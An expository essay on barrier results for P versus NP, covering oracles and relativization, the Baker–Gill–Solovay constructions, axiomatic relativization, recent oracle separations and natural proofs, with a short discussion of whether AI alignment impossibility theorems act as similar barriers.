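# Barrier results in complexity theory, and whether impossibility theorems about AI alignment play the same role

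## P versus NP and what a barrier result says

Computational complexity theory studies how much time, memory or other resources it takes to solve a problem. Its central open question, P versus NP, asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin posed the question independently in the early 1970s. A *barrier result* is a theorem that no proof using a specified family of techniques can settle a given question. Three famous barriers for P versus NP are relativization (1975), natural proofs (1994) and algebrization (2008).

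Research on AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, has produced impossibility theorems. Whether they play the same role as barriers in complexity theory depends on what exactly a barrier rules out.

### P, NP and NP-completeness

*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, illustrates the question with an example. An employee of Meta must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, which graph theorists call a clique. The employee has the complete record of who is friends with whom. Checking a proposed group is easy, because 300 people form only 44,850 pairs and a program can look up each one. Finding a group is much harder, because a billion users form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ groups of 300 and nobody knows a method significantly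 faster than trying them all.

P and NP are classes of yes-or-no problems. A problem is in P if some algorithm answers it correctly on every input within n^k + k steps, where n is the length of the input and k is a fixed number. Such an algorithm runs in *polynomial time*. A problem is in NP if every yes answer has a short certificate that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For the question "does this network contain a clique of this size?", the certificate is a list of the clique's members. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", after an older definition that used machines able to branch into several computations at once. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checking algorithm can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. No one knows whether every problem in NP is also in P.

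Fortnow's example needs one change to fit these definitions. If the size of the clique stays at 300 while the network grows, the number of groups grows roughly like n³⁰⁰, where n is now the number of users, and that is a polynomial, though a useless one. The problem that complexity theorists call Clique therefore takes the size of the group as part of the input, which makes exhaustive search take exponential time. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, the official statement of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute's million-dollar prize, concedes that an algorithm needing n¹⁰⁰ steps could not run even on an input of length 10. He defends the definition with the thesis that a natural problem has a practical algorithm if and only if it has a polynomial-time one. Aaronson (2017), in *P ?= NP*, adds a mathematical reason. The polynomials are the smallest class of functions that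 contains the linear ones and is closed under addition, multiplication and composition, so a fast program that calls other fast programs still counts as fast. Even so, polynomial time does not always correspond to practical speed. P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow for anyone to use, and existing software could handle the cases people care about even if P differs from NP.

Clique is one of the hardest problems in NP because it is *NP-complete*, meaning that it is in NP and every problem in NP reduces to it. A *reduction* from one problem to another translates each question in the first into a question in the second with the same answer, in polynomial time. Cook showed in 1971 that NP-complete problems exist. One of them is 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each made of three variables or negated variables joined by "or". The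 idea of the proof is to write the computation of any checker for an NP problem as a formula, with variables standing for the unknown certificate. The formula has a satisfying assignment exactly when some certificate would make the checker accept.

A simple construction turns 3-SAT into Clique. Given a formula with m clauses, draw a point for each entry in each clause, and join two points if they come from different clauses and do not contradict each other. A clique of m points picks one entry from every clause, all consistent, and so gives a satisfying assignment. Conversely, any satisfying assignment gives such a clique. A fast algorithm for Clique would therefore give fast algorithms for 3-SAT and, through it, every other problem in NP. The year after Cook's paper, Richard Karp used the same kind of argument to show that 20 more natural problems are NP-complete, and tens of thousands are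 now known.

An algorithm that solved 3-SAT in n² steps could, by Cook's estimate, factor 200-digit numbers in a few minutes, which would break widely used encryption. It could also find a formal proof of any theorem that has one of reasonable length, since checking a formal proof takes polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ. The question was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis had made P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

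### Machines, circuits and lower bounds

Counting steps requires a model of a computer. The standard model is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936. It has a finite control that moves along a tape divided into squares, reading and writing symbols. A Turing machine can generally simulate more elaborate computers while at most squaring or cubing the running time. The square or cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial, so P does not depend on which of these machines is used. Every Turing machine has a finite description in symbols, so all of them can be put in a numbered list. A single *universal* machine can read any such description and simulate the machine it describes.

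A second model is the Boolean circuit, a network of AND, OR and NOT gates that takes inputs of one fixed length. Solving a problem therefore requires a family of circuits, one for each input length. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and the class P/poly contains the problems that some circuit family solves with size growing at most polynomially in the input length. Every problem in P is in P/poly, because one can unroll a polynomial-time computation into polynomially many gates.

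The converse fails because no single program has to produce the circuits. For example, no algorithm can decide, from a string of n zeros, whether the nth Turing machine in a fixed list ever halts. But for each length the answer is a single bit, which can be built into a trivial circuit.

This generosity makes circuits a demanding but attractive target. A proof that some NP problem has no polynomial-size circuits would establish that NP is not contained in P/poly, which implies P ≠ NP. The circuit statement may be strictly stronger, but Aaronson observes that most of the techniques people have explored for P ≠ NP would prove it too if they worked at all. A large part of the appeal is that a circuit is a finite object that one can take apart gate by gate.

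A *lower bound* is a proof that a problem needs at least a certain amount of time, circuit size or another resource. Proving a lower bound is much harder than finding an algorithm, because it means ruling out every more efficient algorithm, including those nobody has thought of, whereas one good algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easy. Fortnow notes that a proof of P ≠ NP would have to show, among infinitely many other things, that no setting of a neural network's weights solves Clique efficiently.

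The proof also could not rely only on the number of possible assignments. In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a randomized algorithm that solves 3-SAT with n variables in about (4/3)ⁿ steps, far fewer than the 2ⁿ steps needed to try every assignment. 2-SAT, the same problem with two entries per clause, can be solved in linear time, so an argument that 3-SAT is hard because there are 2ⁿ assignments to reject would wrongly imply that 2-SAT is hard too.

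### Diagonalization and the time hierarchy theorem

Some lower bounds have been proved, and the oldest method for proving them is *diagonalization*, which constructs a problem that every machine on a list gets wrong on at least one input, usually by simulating the machines. Georg Cantor invented the method in the nineteenth century to show that the real numbers are uncountable, and Turing used it to show that no algorithm decides which programs halt. The basic result it gives in complexity theory is the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965. Roughly, machines can solve more problems when given more time.

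In *Diagonalization*, Arora illustrates the theorem for linear and quadratic time with a machine D. On an input of j zeros followed by k ones, D constructs the kth machine on the list and runs it on that input for n^1.5 steps, where n = j + k. If the kth machine accepts within that time, D rejects. In every other case, D accepts. Keeping a clock multiplies the running time by a logarithmic factor, so D still finishes in fewer than n² steps on long inputs.

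Suppose that some machine, number k on the list, solves the same problem as D in at most cn + d steps, for constants c and d. For large enough j, n^1.5 comfortably exceeds cn + d, so D has enough time to finish the simulation on the input with j zeros and k ones. D then gives the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that both machines solve the same problem. Therefore no linear-time machine solves D's problem, although D solves it in quadratic time.

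The method is named after the diagonal of a table with one row for each machine and one column for each input. D reverses the entries along the diagonal, so its row of answers differs from every row in the table. *Diagonalization*, a draft chapter of Arora and Barak's textbook (2006), states the general theorem that more problems can be solved in time g(n) than in time f(n) whenever f(n) log f(n) grows more slowly than g(n).

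Given exponential time, D can run longer than any polynomial-time machine, so some problems solvable in exponential time lie outside P. NP sits between these two classes, because trying all possible certificates takes exponential time. NP therefore differs from P, from exponential time, or from both, but nobody has proved either difference. If we repeat the argument for NP in the obvious way, D must itself solve an NP problem, which limits it to one fixed polynomial amount of time. The machines it must differ from include some that run for n¹⁰ steps, some for n¹⁰⁰, and so on without limit. D could succeed only if the power to guess certificates somehow made up for the missing time.

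### Four kinds of negative claim

Discussions of what mathematics cannot do tend to run together several claims of very different strength.

An *impossibility theorem* states that no object, such as an algorithm, an agent or a voting rule, has all of a stated list of properties. For example, Turing proved that no algorithm correctly decides, for every program, whether that program halts. No future work will produce such an algorithm, but the theorem rules out only an algorithm with all of those properties. People can still prove that a particular program halts, or write programs that obviously halt. P ≠ NP would also be an impossibility theorem if someone proved it.

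An *independence result* shows that a given formal system can neither prove nor refute some statement. The best-known case is the continuum hypothesis, the claim that no set is larger than the set of integers but smaller than the set of all sets of integers. Aaronson's *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* recounts how Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen between them showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, leave the hypothesis undecided.

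Since the 1970s, some people have speculated that P versus NP might be independent in the same way. In his 2017 survey, Aaronson calls this unlikely because every celebrated independence result he knows of falls into one of five categories, none of which would include P versus NP. Even if it were independent, the question would still have a true answer, because a polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT either exists or doesn't.

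A barrier result is weaker than an independence result, because it shows only that a family of techniques cannot prove a statement. It leaves open whether the statement is true and whether other techniques could prove it. *Complexity Barriers as Independence* (Kolokolova, 2016) shows that the difference is partly a matter of presentation, because one can define a deliberately limited formal theory that captures the techniques, and the barrier then becomes independence from that theory. The two kinds of result still differ in the strength of the theory involved. Mathematicians already have proofs that go beyond the limited theories, so the classical barriers indicate, in Aaronson's words, "weaknesses in certain techniques, rather than in the foundations of mathematics".

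Programmers and engineers have looked for fast algorithms for NP-complete problems for decades, with strong commercial motives, and have found none. Hundreds of people have also announced proofs of P ≠ NP that turned out to be wrong. These failures are evidence that both tasks are difficult, but they are evidence about people's efforts, and no theorem follows from them.

In 2010 Vinay Deolalikar announced a proof that P ≠ NP, which relied on statistical properties of the solutions to random 3-SAT problems. Critics pointed out that random instances of XorSat, a variant that can be solved in polynomial time, have solutions with the same properties. If the argument worked, it would also have shown an easy problem to be hard. A barrier result uses similar reasoning against a whole family of arguments at once, by moving them to a setting where their conclusion is false.

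### One argument, two worlds

Lecture notes from the University of Illinois introduce the idea of a barrier result through a much older problem. Euclid's parallel postulate, in a common modern form, states that through a point outside a line there is at most one line that never meets it. For centuries mathematicians tried to derive the postulate from Euclid's other axioms. In the nineteenth century they showed why these attempts had failed by constructing a geometry in which the other axioms hold but the postulate does not.

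One such construction, the hyperbolic plane, fits inside a disc. Its points are the points in the disc's interior, and its lines are the disc's chords. With a suitable definition of distance and angle, all of Euclid's other axioms are true there. The parallel postulate is false, because many chords through a point not on a given chord never meet that chord. A proof of the postulate from the other axioms would hold wherever those axioms are true, including inside the disc, so no such proof exists. The ordinary plane, where the postulate is true, rules out a refutation in the same way.

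The same pattern applies to proof techniques. A family of techniques cannot prove a statement if there is a world in which every argument in the family remains valid but the statement is false. The family also cannot refute the statement if there is a second world in which the arguments remain valid and the statement is true. For P versus NP, these worlds consist of computers with altered abilities. The relativization and algebrization barriers have this form, while the natural proofs barrier instead relies on an assumption about cryptography.

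Euclid's other axioms cannot decide the parallel postulate, so a geometer can only adopt it or reject it. Someone working on P versus NP, however, can draw on facts about real computation that fail in the altered worlds. A barrier shows that any successful proof must use at least one such fact. This is why Kolokolova can offer both a pessimistic reading of barriers, that they show the questions are intrinsically hard, and an optimistic one, that they point researchers toward techniques they might otherwise have overlooked.

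Impossibility results about AI alignment can be read in two similar ways. An aligned AI system would do what its designers or users intend, even in situations they did not foresee and could not test. Some theorems in this area state that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave acceptably. Others state that no agent or decision rule can have every property on a given list of desirable ones. By the definitions above, these are impossibility theorems, and being discouraging does not make them barriers. They might still show that the problem is deeply difficult, as people often believe barriers do. Or they might only rule out naive approaches, such as trying to build a checker that works on every program, and leave more limited but useful goals within reach.

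## Relativization: arguments that ignore how a computation works

The relativization barrier comes from giving every computer the same extra ability and asking whether this changes how P compares with NP. In *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question*, Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975) found one such ability that makes P equal NP and another that makes them differ.

### Oracle machines

The extra ability is access to an *oracle*, a fixed set of strings that a machine can consult. Turing introduced the idea in 1939. An oracle machine is an ordinary Turing machine with an extra tape and three special states. To consult an oracle A, the machine writes a string on the extra tape and enters its query state. At the next step it moves to its "yes" state if the string belongs to A, and to its "no" state otherwise.

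Writing a long question takes time, but the answer always arrives in one step, however hard A is to compute. If A is the set of all programs that halt, for example, a machine with oracle A can solve the halting problem by asking one question. (Research on debate between AI systems uses the same device to stand for human judgement.)

P^A is the class of problems that machines with oracle A can solve in polynomial time. NP^A is the class of problems whose yes answers such machines can check in polynomial time, given a short certificate.

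### Why diagonalization and simulation relativize

Suppose we give an oracle A to the machine D and to every machine on the list in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem. When the kth machine queries A during the simulation, D makes the same query and passes on the answer. D still finishes in time and gives a different answer from each machine on the list for some input. So for every oracle A, some problems solvable in exponential time with A lie outside P^A.

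According to the University of Amsterdam lecture slides *Computational Complexity*, diagonalization relies on two facts: strings can encode machines, and one machine can efficiently simulate another. An argument *relativizes* if it stays valid when every machine in it has the same oracle. Both facts remain true with any oracle, so an argument that uses no other facts about machines relativizes.

Many proofs that one class contains another relativize for a similar reason. For example, an exponential-time machine can solve any NP problem by running the checker on every possible certificate. If the checker has an oracle, the machine can use the same oracle to answer the checker's queries. The argument depends only on whether the checker accepts each certificate, not on how it decides.

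### An oracle that makes P equal NP

We can make the two classes equal by choosing an oracle so powerful that certificates no longer help. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. A problem is PSPACE-complete if it is in PSPACE and every problem in PSPACE reduces to it. One example is deciding whether a Boolean formula is true when each variable comes with "for every" or "there exists". Let A be the set of inputs to some PSPACE-complete problem for which the answer is yes.

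NP^A lies inside PSPACE, because any problem in NP^A can be solved with polynomial memory and no oracle. The solver tries the certificates one after another, reusing the same memory each time. Whenever the checker queries A, the solver computes the answer itself. The checker runs in polynomial time, so each query has polynomial length and can be answered with polynomial memory.

In the other direction, a polynomial-time machine with oracle A can solve any problem in PSPACE. Because A is PSPACE-complete, the machine can translate its input into a question about A and ask it. PSPACE therefore lies inside P^A. Since P^A always lies inside NP^A, we have

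NP^A ⊆ PSPACE ⊆ P^A ⊆ NP^A,

and all of these classes are equal.

Baker and colleagues also describe an oracle, A, whose definition refers to A itself. A contains the triple (i, x, 0ⁿ), where 0ⁿ is a string of n zeros, exactly when the ith nondeterministic machine, using A, accepts x in fewer than n steps. This definition is consistent because a computation of fewer than n steps is too short to write a question of length n, so it depends only on shorter strings, whose membership is already fixed. A deterministic machine can then solve any problem in NP^A with one question to A.

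### An oracle that makes P and NP differ

For the opposite result, we need an oracle B that makes some problem's solutions easy to check but hard to find. The problem is to decide, given a string of n zeros, whether B contains any string of length n. This problem is in NP^B for every B, because any string of length n in B serves as a certificate, and the checker can confirm it with one query to B.

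A deterministic machine without a certificate has to search. Suppose n = 100 and the machine runs for n³ steps. It can query at most one string per step, so it can query at most one million strings. There are 2¹⁰⁰ strings of length 100, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, so the machine can query fewer than one in 10²⁴ of them. If all the answers are no, B could still contain one of the remaining strings, or none of them.

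This gap lets us build B so that every polynomial-time machine gets the question wrong for some n. List all the polynomial-time oracle machines as M₁, M₂ and so on, where Mᵢ runs for at most pᵢ(n) steps on inputs of length n. B starts empty, and stage i of the construction deals with Mᵢ:

1. Choose n so that pᵢ(n) < 2ⁿ and so that no machine from an earlier stage had time to ask about a string of length n or more.
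2. Run Mᵢ on the string of n zeros, using B as it currently stands.
3. If Mᵢ accepts, leave B without any string of length n.
4. If Mᵢ rejects, add to B a string of length n that Mᵢ did not ask about. Such a string exists because Mᵢ asked fewer than 2ⁿ questions.

In both cases Mᵢ gives the wrong answer. It gives the same answer with the finished B, because it never queried the string added at step 4, and later stages add only strings too long for it to have queried. The list includes every polynomial-time machine, so none solves the problem, and P^B ≠ NP^B.

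A suitable n always exists because 2ⁿ eventually exceeds any polynomial. For a machine that runs for n³ steps, n = 10 satisfies pᵢ(n) < 2ⁿ, since 1,000 is less than 1,024. For a machine that runs for n¹⁰⁰ steps, n = 1,000 is large enough, since 10³⁰⁰ is less than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰¹.

The construction is itself a diagonalization in which we choose the oracle as well as the problem. It works because a machine can learn about B only by asking about one string at a time. A program solving 3-SAT, by contrast, can read the clauses and use their structure to avoid trying every assignment. P^B ≠ NP^B is therefore a lower bound for blind search, but it does not show whether 3-SAT is hard. Most oracles separate P from NP, in a technical sense due to Kurt Mehlhorn, but this does not settle the question either. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) showed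 that a relationship between classes can hold for almost all oracles and fail when there is no oracle.

### What the two oracles rule out

A relativizing proof that P ≠ NP would also show that P^A ≠ NP^A for the oracle A, and a relativizing proof that P = NP would also show that P^B = NP^B for the oracle B. Both conclusions are false, so neither answer has a relativizing proof.

Baker and colleagues concluded that "ordinary diagonalization methods" were unlikely to prove P ≠ NP. They also doubted that anyone could find a general method for simulating nondeterministic machines in polynomial time, since such a method should work with any oracle. They thought studying "natural, specific decision problems" was a more promising way to separate the classes.

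A proof that P ≠ NP can still use diagonalization, as long as some other step fails with oracle A. A proof that P = NP based on a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would also get past the barrier. The proof relies on Cook's theorem, which turns a checker's computation into an ordinary formula. If the checker uses oracle B, its computation depends on answers that ordinary clauses can't express. The algorithm would still solve 3-SAT with oracle B, but that would not be enough to solve every problem in NP^B quickly.

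*Affine Relativization* (Aydınlıoğlu and Bach, 2017) describes relativization as a "litmus test" for research ideas. If a proposed proof of P ≠ NP would work just as well for computers with an arbitrary oracle, it must contain a mistake, and researchers can give up on the approach without finding the mistake.

### Stating the barrier as axioms

The test is easy to apply informally, but it is less clear what it means for a proof to remain "the same" when machines gain an oracle. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach ask, for example, whether a proof that begins "Suppose P = NP" fails to relativize just because the statement P = NP fails to relativize.

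In 1992 Sanjeev Arora, Russell Impagliazzo and Umesh Vazirani proposed a precise definition of relativization in an unpublished manuscript. They wrote down axioms for the facts about computation that relativizing arguments use. Under their definition, an argument relativizes if it can be carried out from those axioms. Kolokolova sets out the details.

The axioms start from Alan Cobham's 1964 description of polynomial-time functions, which does not mention machines. Cobham considered classes of functions that contain some basic operations, such as addition and multiplication. Applying one function in the class to the output of another must give a function in the class, and so must a limited form of recursion. This recursion processes a number bit by bit, and its output must have polynomial length. Cobham proved that the polynomial-time computable functions are the smallest such class.

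Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani kept the properties but dropped the requirement that the class be the smallest. This allows it to contain extra functions that may be arbitrarily hard to compute. They then added two axioms:

- **Length:** the output of every function in the class is at most polynomially longer than its input.
- **Universal function:** the class contains a function U that can compute any function in the class, given that function's index i, an input x and a time allowance t.

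The universal function makes simulation possible, and therefore diagonalization. The time allowance is necessary because the time hierarchy theorem implies that no single polynomial-time function can compute all the others without it. The complete theory, RCT (for "relativized complexity theory"), combines these axioms with Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers.

The main result is that the standard models of RCT, in which numbers have their usual meaning, correspond exactly to oracles. For any oracle, the functions that polynomial-time machines can compute with it satisfy all the axioms. Conversely, given any class of functions that satisfies the axioms, we can define an oracle that returns the jth bit of U(i, t, x) when queried on (i, t, x, j). A polynomial-time machine can then compute any function in the class by querying the oracle for its output one bit at a time.

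The oracles A and B therefore give two models of RCT. P equals NP in the first but not in the second, so RCT can neither prove nor refute P = NP. It can prove the time hierarchy theorem, which holds in every model. Replacing Peano arithmetic with a stronger theory of numbers would not help, because the restriction comes from the axioms about computation.

Arora, Impagliazzo and Vazirani proposed *local checkability* as a further axiom that would get past the barrier. A single step of a Turing machine changes only a few neighbouring squares of its tape, so anyone with a full record of a computation can check it by looking at small pieces. Cook's theorem depends on this fact.

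According to *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova, 2009), adding local checkability to RCT rules out all the powerful oracles and leaves only those in NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems for which both yes and no answers have short certificates. These oracles are so limited that settling most open questions in the new theory is essentially as hard as settling them for real computers. Local checkability is therefore enough in principle to escape the relativization barrier, but it does not supply a proof.

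### Fortnow's reply

The manuscript also used local checkability to explain why several important theorems about interactive proofs from around 1990 do not relativize. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow instead attributed this to the algebraic methods used to prove the theorems, and argued that local checkability does relativize if the checker has reasonable access to the oracle.

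The checker in the manuscript runs in logarithmic time, so it cannot write down an oracle query as long as the input. That limit alone makes local checkability fail for some oracles. Fortnow let the checker place two pointers on the written record and query whether the string between them belongs to the oracle. Under this rule, local checkability holds for every oracle.

The barrier for P versus NP also depends on letting machines ask the oracle directly about any string they can write down. Baker and colleagues considered a version in which the oracle's strings appear in order on a tape that the machine has to read from the beginning. A polynomial-time machine can then reach only a polynomial amount of the tape, which could have been included in its input instead. Paul Morris pointed out that, in this version, P = NP would imply P^X = NP^X for every oracle X. Constructing an oracle that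 separates the two classes would therefore prove P ≠ NP.

The organizers of a 1993 complexity conference turned down the manuscript and instead arranged a debate between Impagliazzo and Fortnow. Fortnow (2009), in *The Great Oracle Debate of 1993*, recalls that the two found common ground beforehand and that the debate passed "without much fireworks". He accepts that restricting oracles would produce worlds closer to our own. But most known oracle constructions would then no longer work, and he saw little reason to give them up, because no technique had overturned any of the many oracle results published since the debate.

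Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) return to the dispute in *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* and conclude that the answer depends on how much power the checker has. This seems right, and it means that the claim "this theorem does not relativize" is incomplete without a rule for how machines consult the oracle. For P and NP the usual rule is uncontroversial, but for machines with very little time or memory there may be no obvious choice.

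### Oracles as a guide to research

Fortnow defended oracle results mainly on practical grounds. In the nearly twenty years after 1975, complexity theorists proved hundreds of theorems, and by his account all of them relativized except some about interactive proofs. An open question whose answer changed with the oracle was therefore likely to need a new idea.

Failing to find a contrary oracle can be just as informative. Richard Beigel, Nick Reingold and Daniel Spielman worked on whether PP is closed under intersection partly because nobody had found an oracle that made the answer no. (PP contains the problems for which a polynomial-time randomized algorithm is right more than half the time, by however small a margin.) They proved that the answer is yes, and their proof relativizes. Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser tried to build an oracle for which interactive proofs become stronger when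 the verifier can hide its random coin flips. Their failure led them to a proof that hiding the coins adds no power.

A more recent approach uses one tool to look for both proofs and oracles. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds via Communication Complexity of Missing-String* (Chen, Hu and Ren, 2025) describes a problem that Nikhil Vyas and Ryan Williams introduced in 2023. The task is to produce a string of length n that is missing from a given list of fewer than 2ⁿ such strings. If the list consists of the truth tables of all small circuits, any missing string is the truth table of a function that no small circuit computes.

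A method that finds a string missing from a list after reading only a small part of the list gives a relativizing circuit lower bound, and a proof that no such method exists gives an oracle for which the lower bound fails. In 2024 researchers used closely related algorithms to prove exponential circuit lower bounds for Σ₂E, the class of problems solvable in exponential time with two quantifiers, "there exists" followed by "for every". That proof relativizes, so relativizing techniques can still produce new results.

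### Quantum computers and interactive proofs

Oracle separations also continue to appear. In September 2026, Bouland, Huang and colleagues settled an old question about the classes BQP and IP in *BQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize*. BQP contains the problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. IP contains the problems with an interactive proof, in which a polynomial-time verifier with random coins exchanges messages with a prover of unlimited computing power. If the correct answer is yes, some prover must convince the verifier with probability at least 2/3, and if it is no, no prover may succeed with probability above 1/3.

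Without an oracle, BQP lies inside IP, because polynomial memory is enough to simulate a quantum computer and IP = PSPACE. Bouland and colleagues built an oracle O for which BQP^O does not lie inside IP^O.

Their oracle contains pairs of enormous tables, f and g, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every n-bit string. The problem, called Forrelation, is to decide whether f is correlated with the Fourier transform of g. The measure of correlation is

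forr(f, g) = 2^(−3n/2) · Σ f(x) · (−1)^(x·y) · g(y),

where the sum runs over all n-bit strings x and y, and x·y is the number of positions in which both have a 1. The result always lies between −1 and 1. For two independent random tables it is almost certainly close to 0, while Bouland and colleagues use a way of generating correlated tables for which it is almost certainly at least 1/4. A quantum algorithm that consults the tables once accepts with probability (1 + forr(f, g))/2, so repeating it a fixed number of times reliably distinguishes the two cases.

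The difficult part is showing that a classical verifier cannot distinguish independent tables from correlated ones, even with a prover's help. We can picture the interaction as a tree. The chance of acceptance at each point is the average over the branches if the verifier flips coins there, and the maximum if the prover replies, because the prover chooses the best reply. Bouland and colleagues replaced each maximum with a smooth approximation and tracked the result as the tables changed gradually from independent to correlated. On average, the verifier's chance of accepting changed by an amount exponentially small in n.

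For each n, a coin flip decides whether the oracle includes a correlated pair or an independent one. The problem is to tell which kind of pair it includes. A quantum machine can do this, but any particular verifier is right about a given large n with probability at most 0.8. Across infinitely many values of n, the verifier is almost certain to make a mistake. Since there are only countably many verifiers, there is a single oracle on which they all fail.

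None of this contradicts the theorem that BQP lies inside IP. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach point out that we attach an oracle to a class's definition, not to the set of problems it contains. IP and PSPACE contain the same problems, but IP^O and PSPACE^O can differ because their definitions use the oracle differently. An oracle separation between two classes is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the classes differ without the oracle.

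In the known interactive proof for BQP, the prover needs far more computing power than a quantum computer has. Researchers would like a protocol in which an ordinary quantum computer can convince a classical user that its answers are correct. The oracle result implies that any such protocol must include a non-relativizing ingredient. Urmila Mahadev's 2018 protocol does, because it relies on a cryptographic assumption. Whether a protocol exists without such an assumption is still open, and the oracle does not rule one out.

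In MIP, by contrast, the verifier questions several provers who cannot communicate with one another. Aaronson and colleagues showed that BQP^O lies inside MIP^O for every oracle O. The provers answer questions about a huge record of the quantum state after each step of the computation. When the quantum computer queries the oracle, each number in its state either stays the same or changes sign. The verifier can check whether any given number should change sign by querying the oracle once, so the proof works with every oracle.

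The two results together give the first oracle that separates IP from MIP. Fortnow had asked for one in his 1989 thesis, as he notes in *Open No More* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced the idea behind the first version of Bouland and colleagues' proof, which they then simplified and extended. By November, *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (2026) had strengthened the result to EQP, the problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time with no chance of error.

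## Natural proofs: why evidence of hardness can defeat itself

The relativization barrier was one reason researchers in the 1980s turned from machines to circuits, whose gates expose detail that an oracle hides. The new methods soon gave strong lower bounds for restricted circuits but stalled well short of P/poly. *Natural Proofs* (Razborov and Rudich, 1999), first presented in 1994, offered an explanation. Almost all the known proofs relied on properties of functions that are both common and easy to test, and a proof of this kind against P/poly would also break strong cryptography.

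### The parity lower bound

The parity function outputs 1 if an odd number of its n input bits are 1. General circuits can compute it easily with a chain of n − 1 exclusive-or steps, each made of a few gates. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates on any path from an input to the output, and the depth of this chain grows with n. AC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of polynomial size and constant depth whose AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. In the early 1980s researchers asked whether parity is in AC⁰.

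Depth-two circuits need exponentially many gates to compute parity. Suppose a circuit computes the parity of n variables as an OR of ANDs. Each AND that can output 1 must include all n variables, because flipping an omitted variable would change the parity but not the AND's output. Each such AND therefore outputs 1 on exactly one input, and the circuit needs one for each of the 2^(n−1) inputs with odd parity. For n = 20, that is 524,288 AND gates.

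Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved that polynomial-size circuits of constant depth cannot compute parity, and Miklós Ajtai independently found the same result. Andrew Yao strengthened it, and Johan Håstad then showed in 1986 that a circuit of depth d needs size exponential in n^(1/(d−1)) to compute the parity of n bits.

These proofs, apart from Ajtai's, use *random restrictions*. A random restriction leaves a small random set of variables free and sets the rest to 0 or 1 by coin flips, which makes a shallow circuit much simpler. An AND gate with many inputs almost certainly receives a 0, which makes it constant. An AND gate with few inputs probably keeps hardly any free variables.

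Håstad's *switching lemma* makes this precise for two layers of gates. It applies to an OR of ANDs that each have at most t inputs. If we leave each variable free with probability p, then with probability at least 1 − (5pt)^s, we can rewrite the result as an AND of ORs that each have fewer than s inputs. The new AND gates can merge with the AND gates in the layer above, so the circuit loses a layer. After enough rounds only two layers remain, and setting a few more variables makes the circuit constant while other variables are still free.

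Parity never becomes constant in this way while a variable is still free, because flipping that variable changes the answer. A small constant-depth circuit therefore cannot compute parity.

### The property behind the proof

The argument shows that every function in AC⁰ becomes constant under some restriction that leaves k variables free, where k depends on the circuit's size and depth. A function is *robust* if no such restriction makes it constant. Parity is robust, so it is not in AC⁰. But nearly every other function is also robust, and robustness is easy to test.

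A function of 20 variables has a truth table of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits, one for each input. (The lower bound is weak at this size, but the example illustrates the test.) If k = 10, there are 189,190,144 restrictions, and each leaves 1,024 entries of the table. The test checks whether any restriction leaves entries that are all equal, which takes about 1.9 × 10¹¹ lookups. This is less than the square of the table's length, and the same bound holds for every n and k.

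If we fill in the table with coin flips, the chance that 1,024 given entries all agree is 2^(−1023). Adding up this chance over all the restrictions gives a total below 2^(−995), so a random function is almost certainly robust.

Razborov and Rudich turned these observations into three conditions on a property of Boolean functions. The truth table of a function on n bits has length N = 2ⁿ.

- **Constructive:** given a function's truth table, an algorithm can decide in time polynomial in N whether the function has the property.
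- **Large:** at least a fraction 1/N^c of all functions of n variables have the property, for some constant c.
- **Useful against P/poly:** if the functions f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on all have the property, then for every constant k, the smallest circuit for fₙ has more than n^k gates once n is large enough.

For n = 20, a test that runs in time N² may take about 1.1 × 10¹² steps. With c = 1, at least one function in 1,048,576 must have the property. There are 2^1,048,576 functions in total, a number with 315,653 digits.

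A property is *natural* if it contains a smaller property that is both constructive and large. A *natural proof* against P/poly is one that contains a more or less explicit definition of a natural property useful against P/poly. The same definition works for any other circuit class. For example, robustness is natural and useful against AC⁰.

Constructivity is a weak requirement, since polynomial in N means exponential in n. Razborov and Rudich justified it by observing that most properties studied in combinatorics satisfy it. The property of having no small circuits apparently does not. This property is useful by definition, and a counting argument that goes back to Claude Shannon shows that it is large. A bound in *Almost-Natural Proofs* (Chow, 2008) implies that fewer than 2^115,384 functions of 20 variables have circuits with at most 8,000 gates. Almost all the 2^1,048,576 functions therefore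 need more gates, but the obvious way to check whether a given function does is to try all the small circuits.

Finding the natural property in a proof can take some work. In 1987 Roman Smolensky proved that constant-depth circuits cannot compute parity, even with additional gates that count modulo 3. He showed that low-degree polynomials modulo 3 approximate every function that such circuits compute, but do not approximate parity. Nobody knows how to test quickly whether a function has such an approximation.

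Razborov and Rudich found a narrower property. For odd n, a function f has the property if the functions of the form f·g + h, where g and h are polynomials of degree less than n/2, span at least three quarters of the space of all functions. Checking this requires computing the rank of a matrix, which takes time polynomial in N. For every f, either f or its exclusive-or with parity has the property, so at least half of all functions have it.

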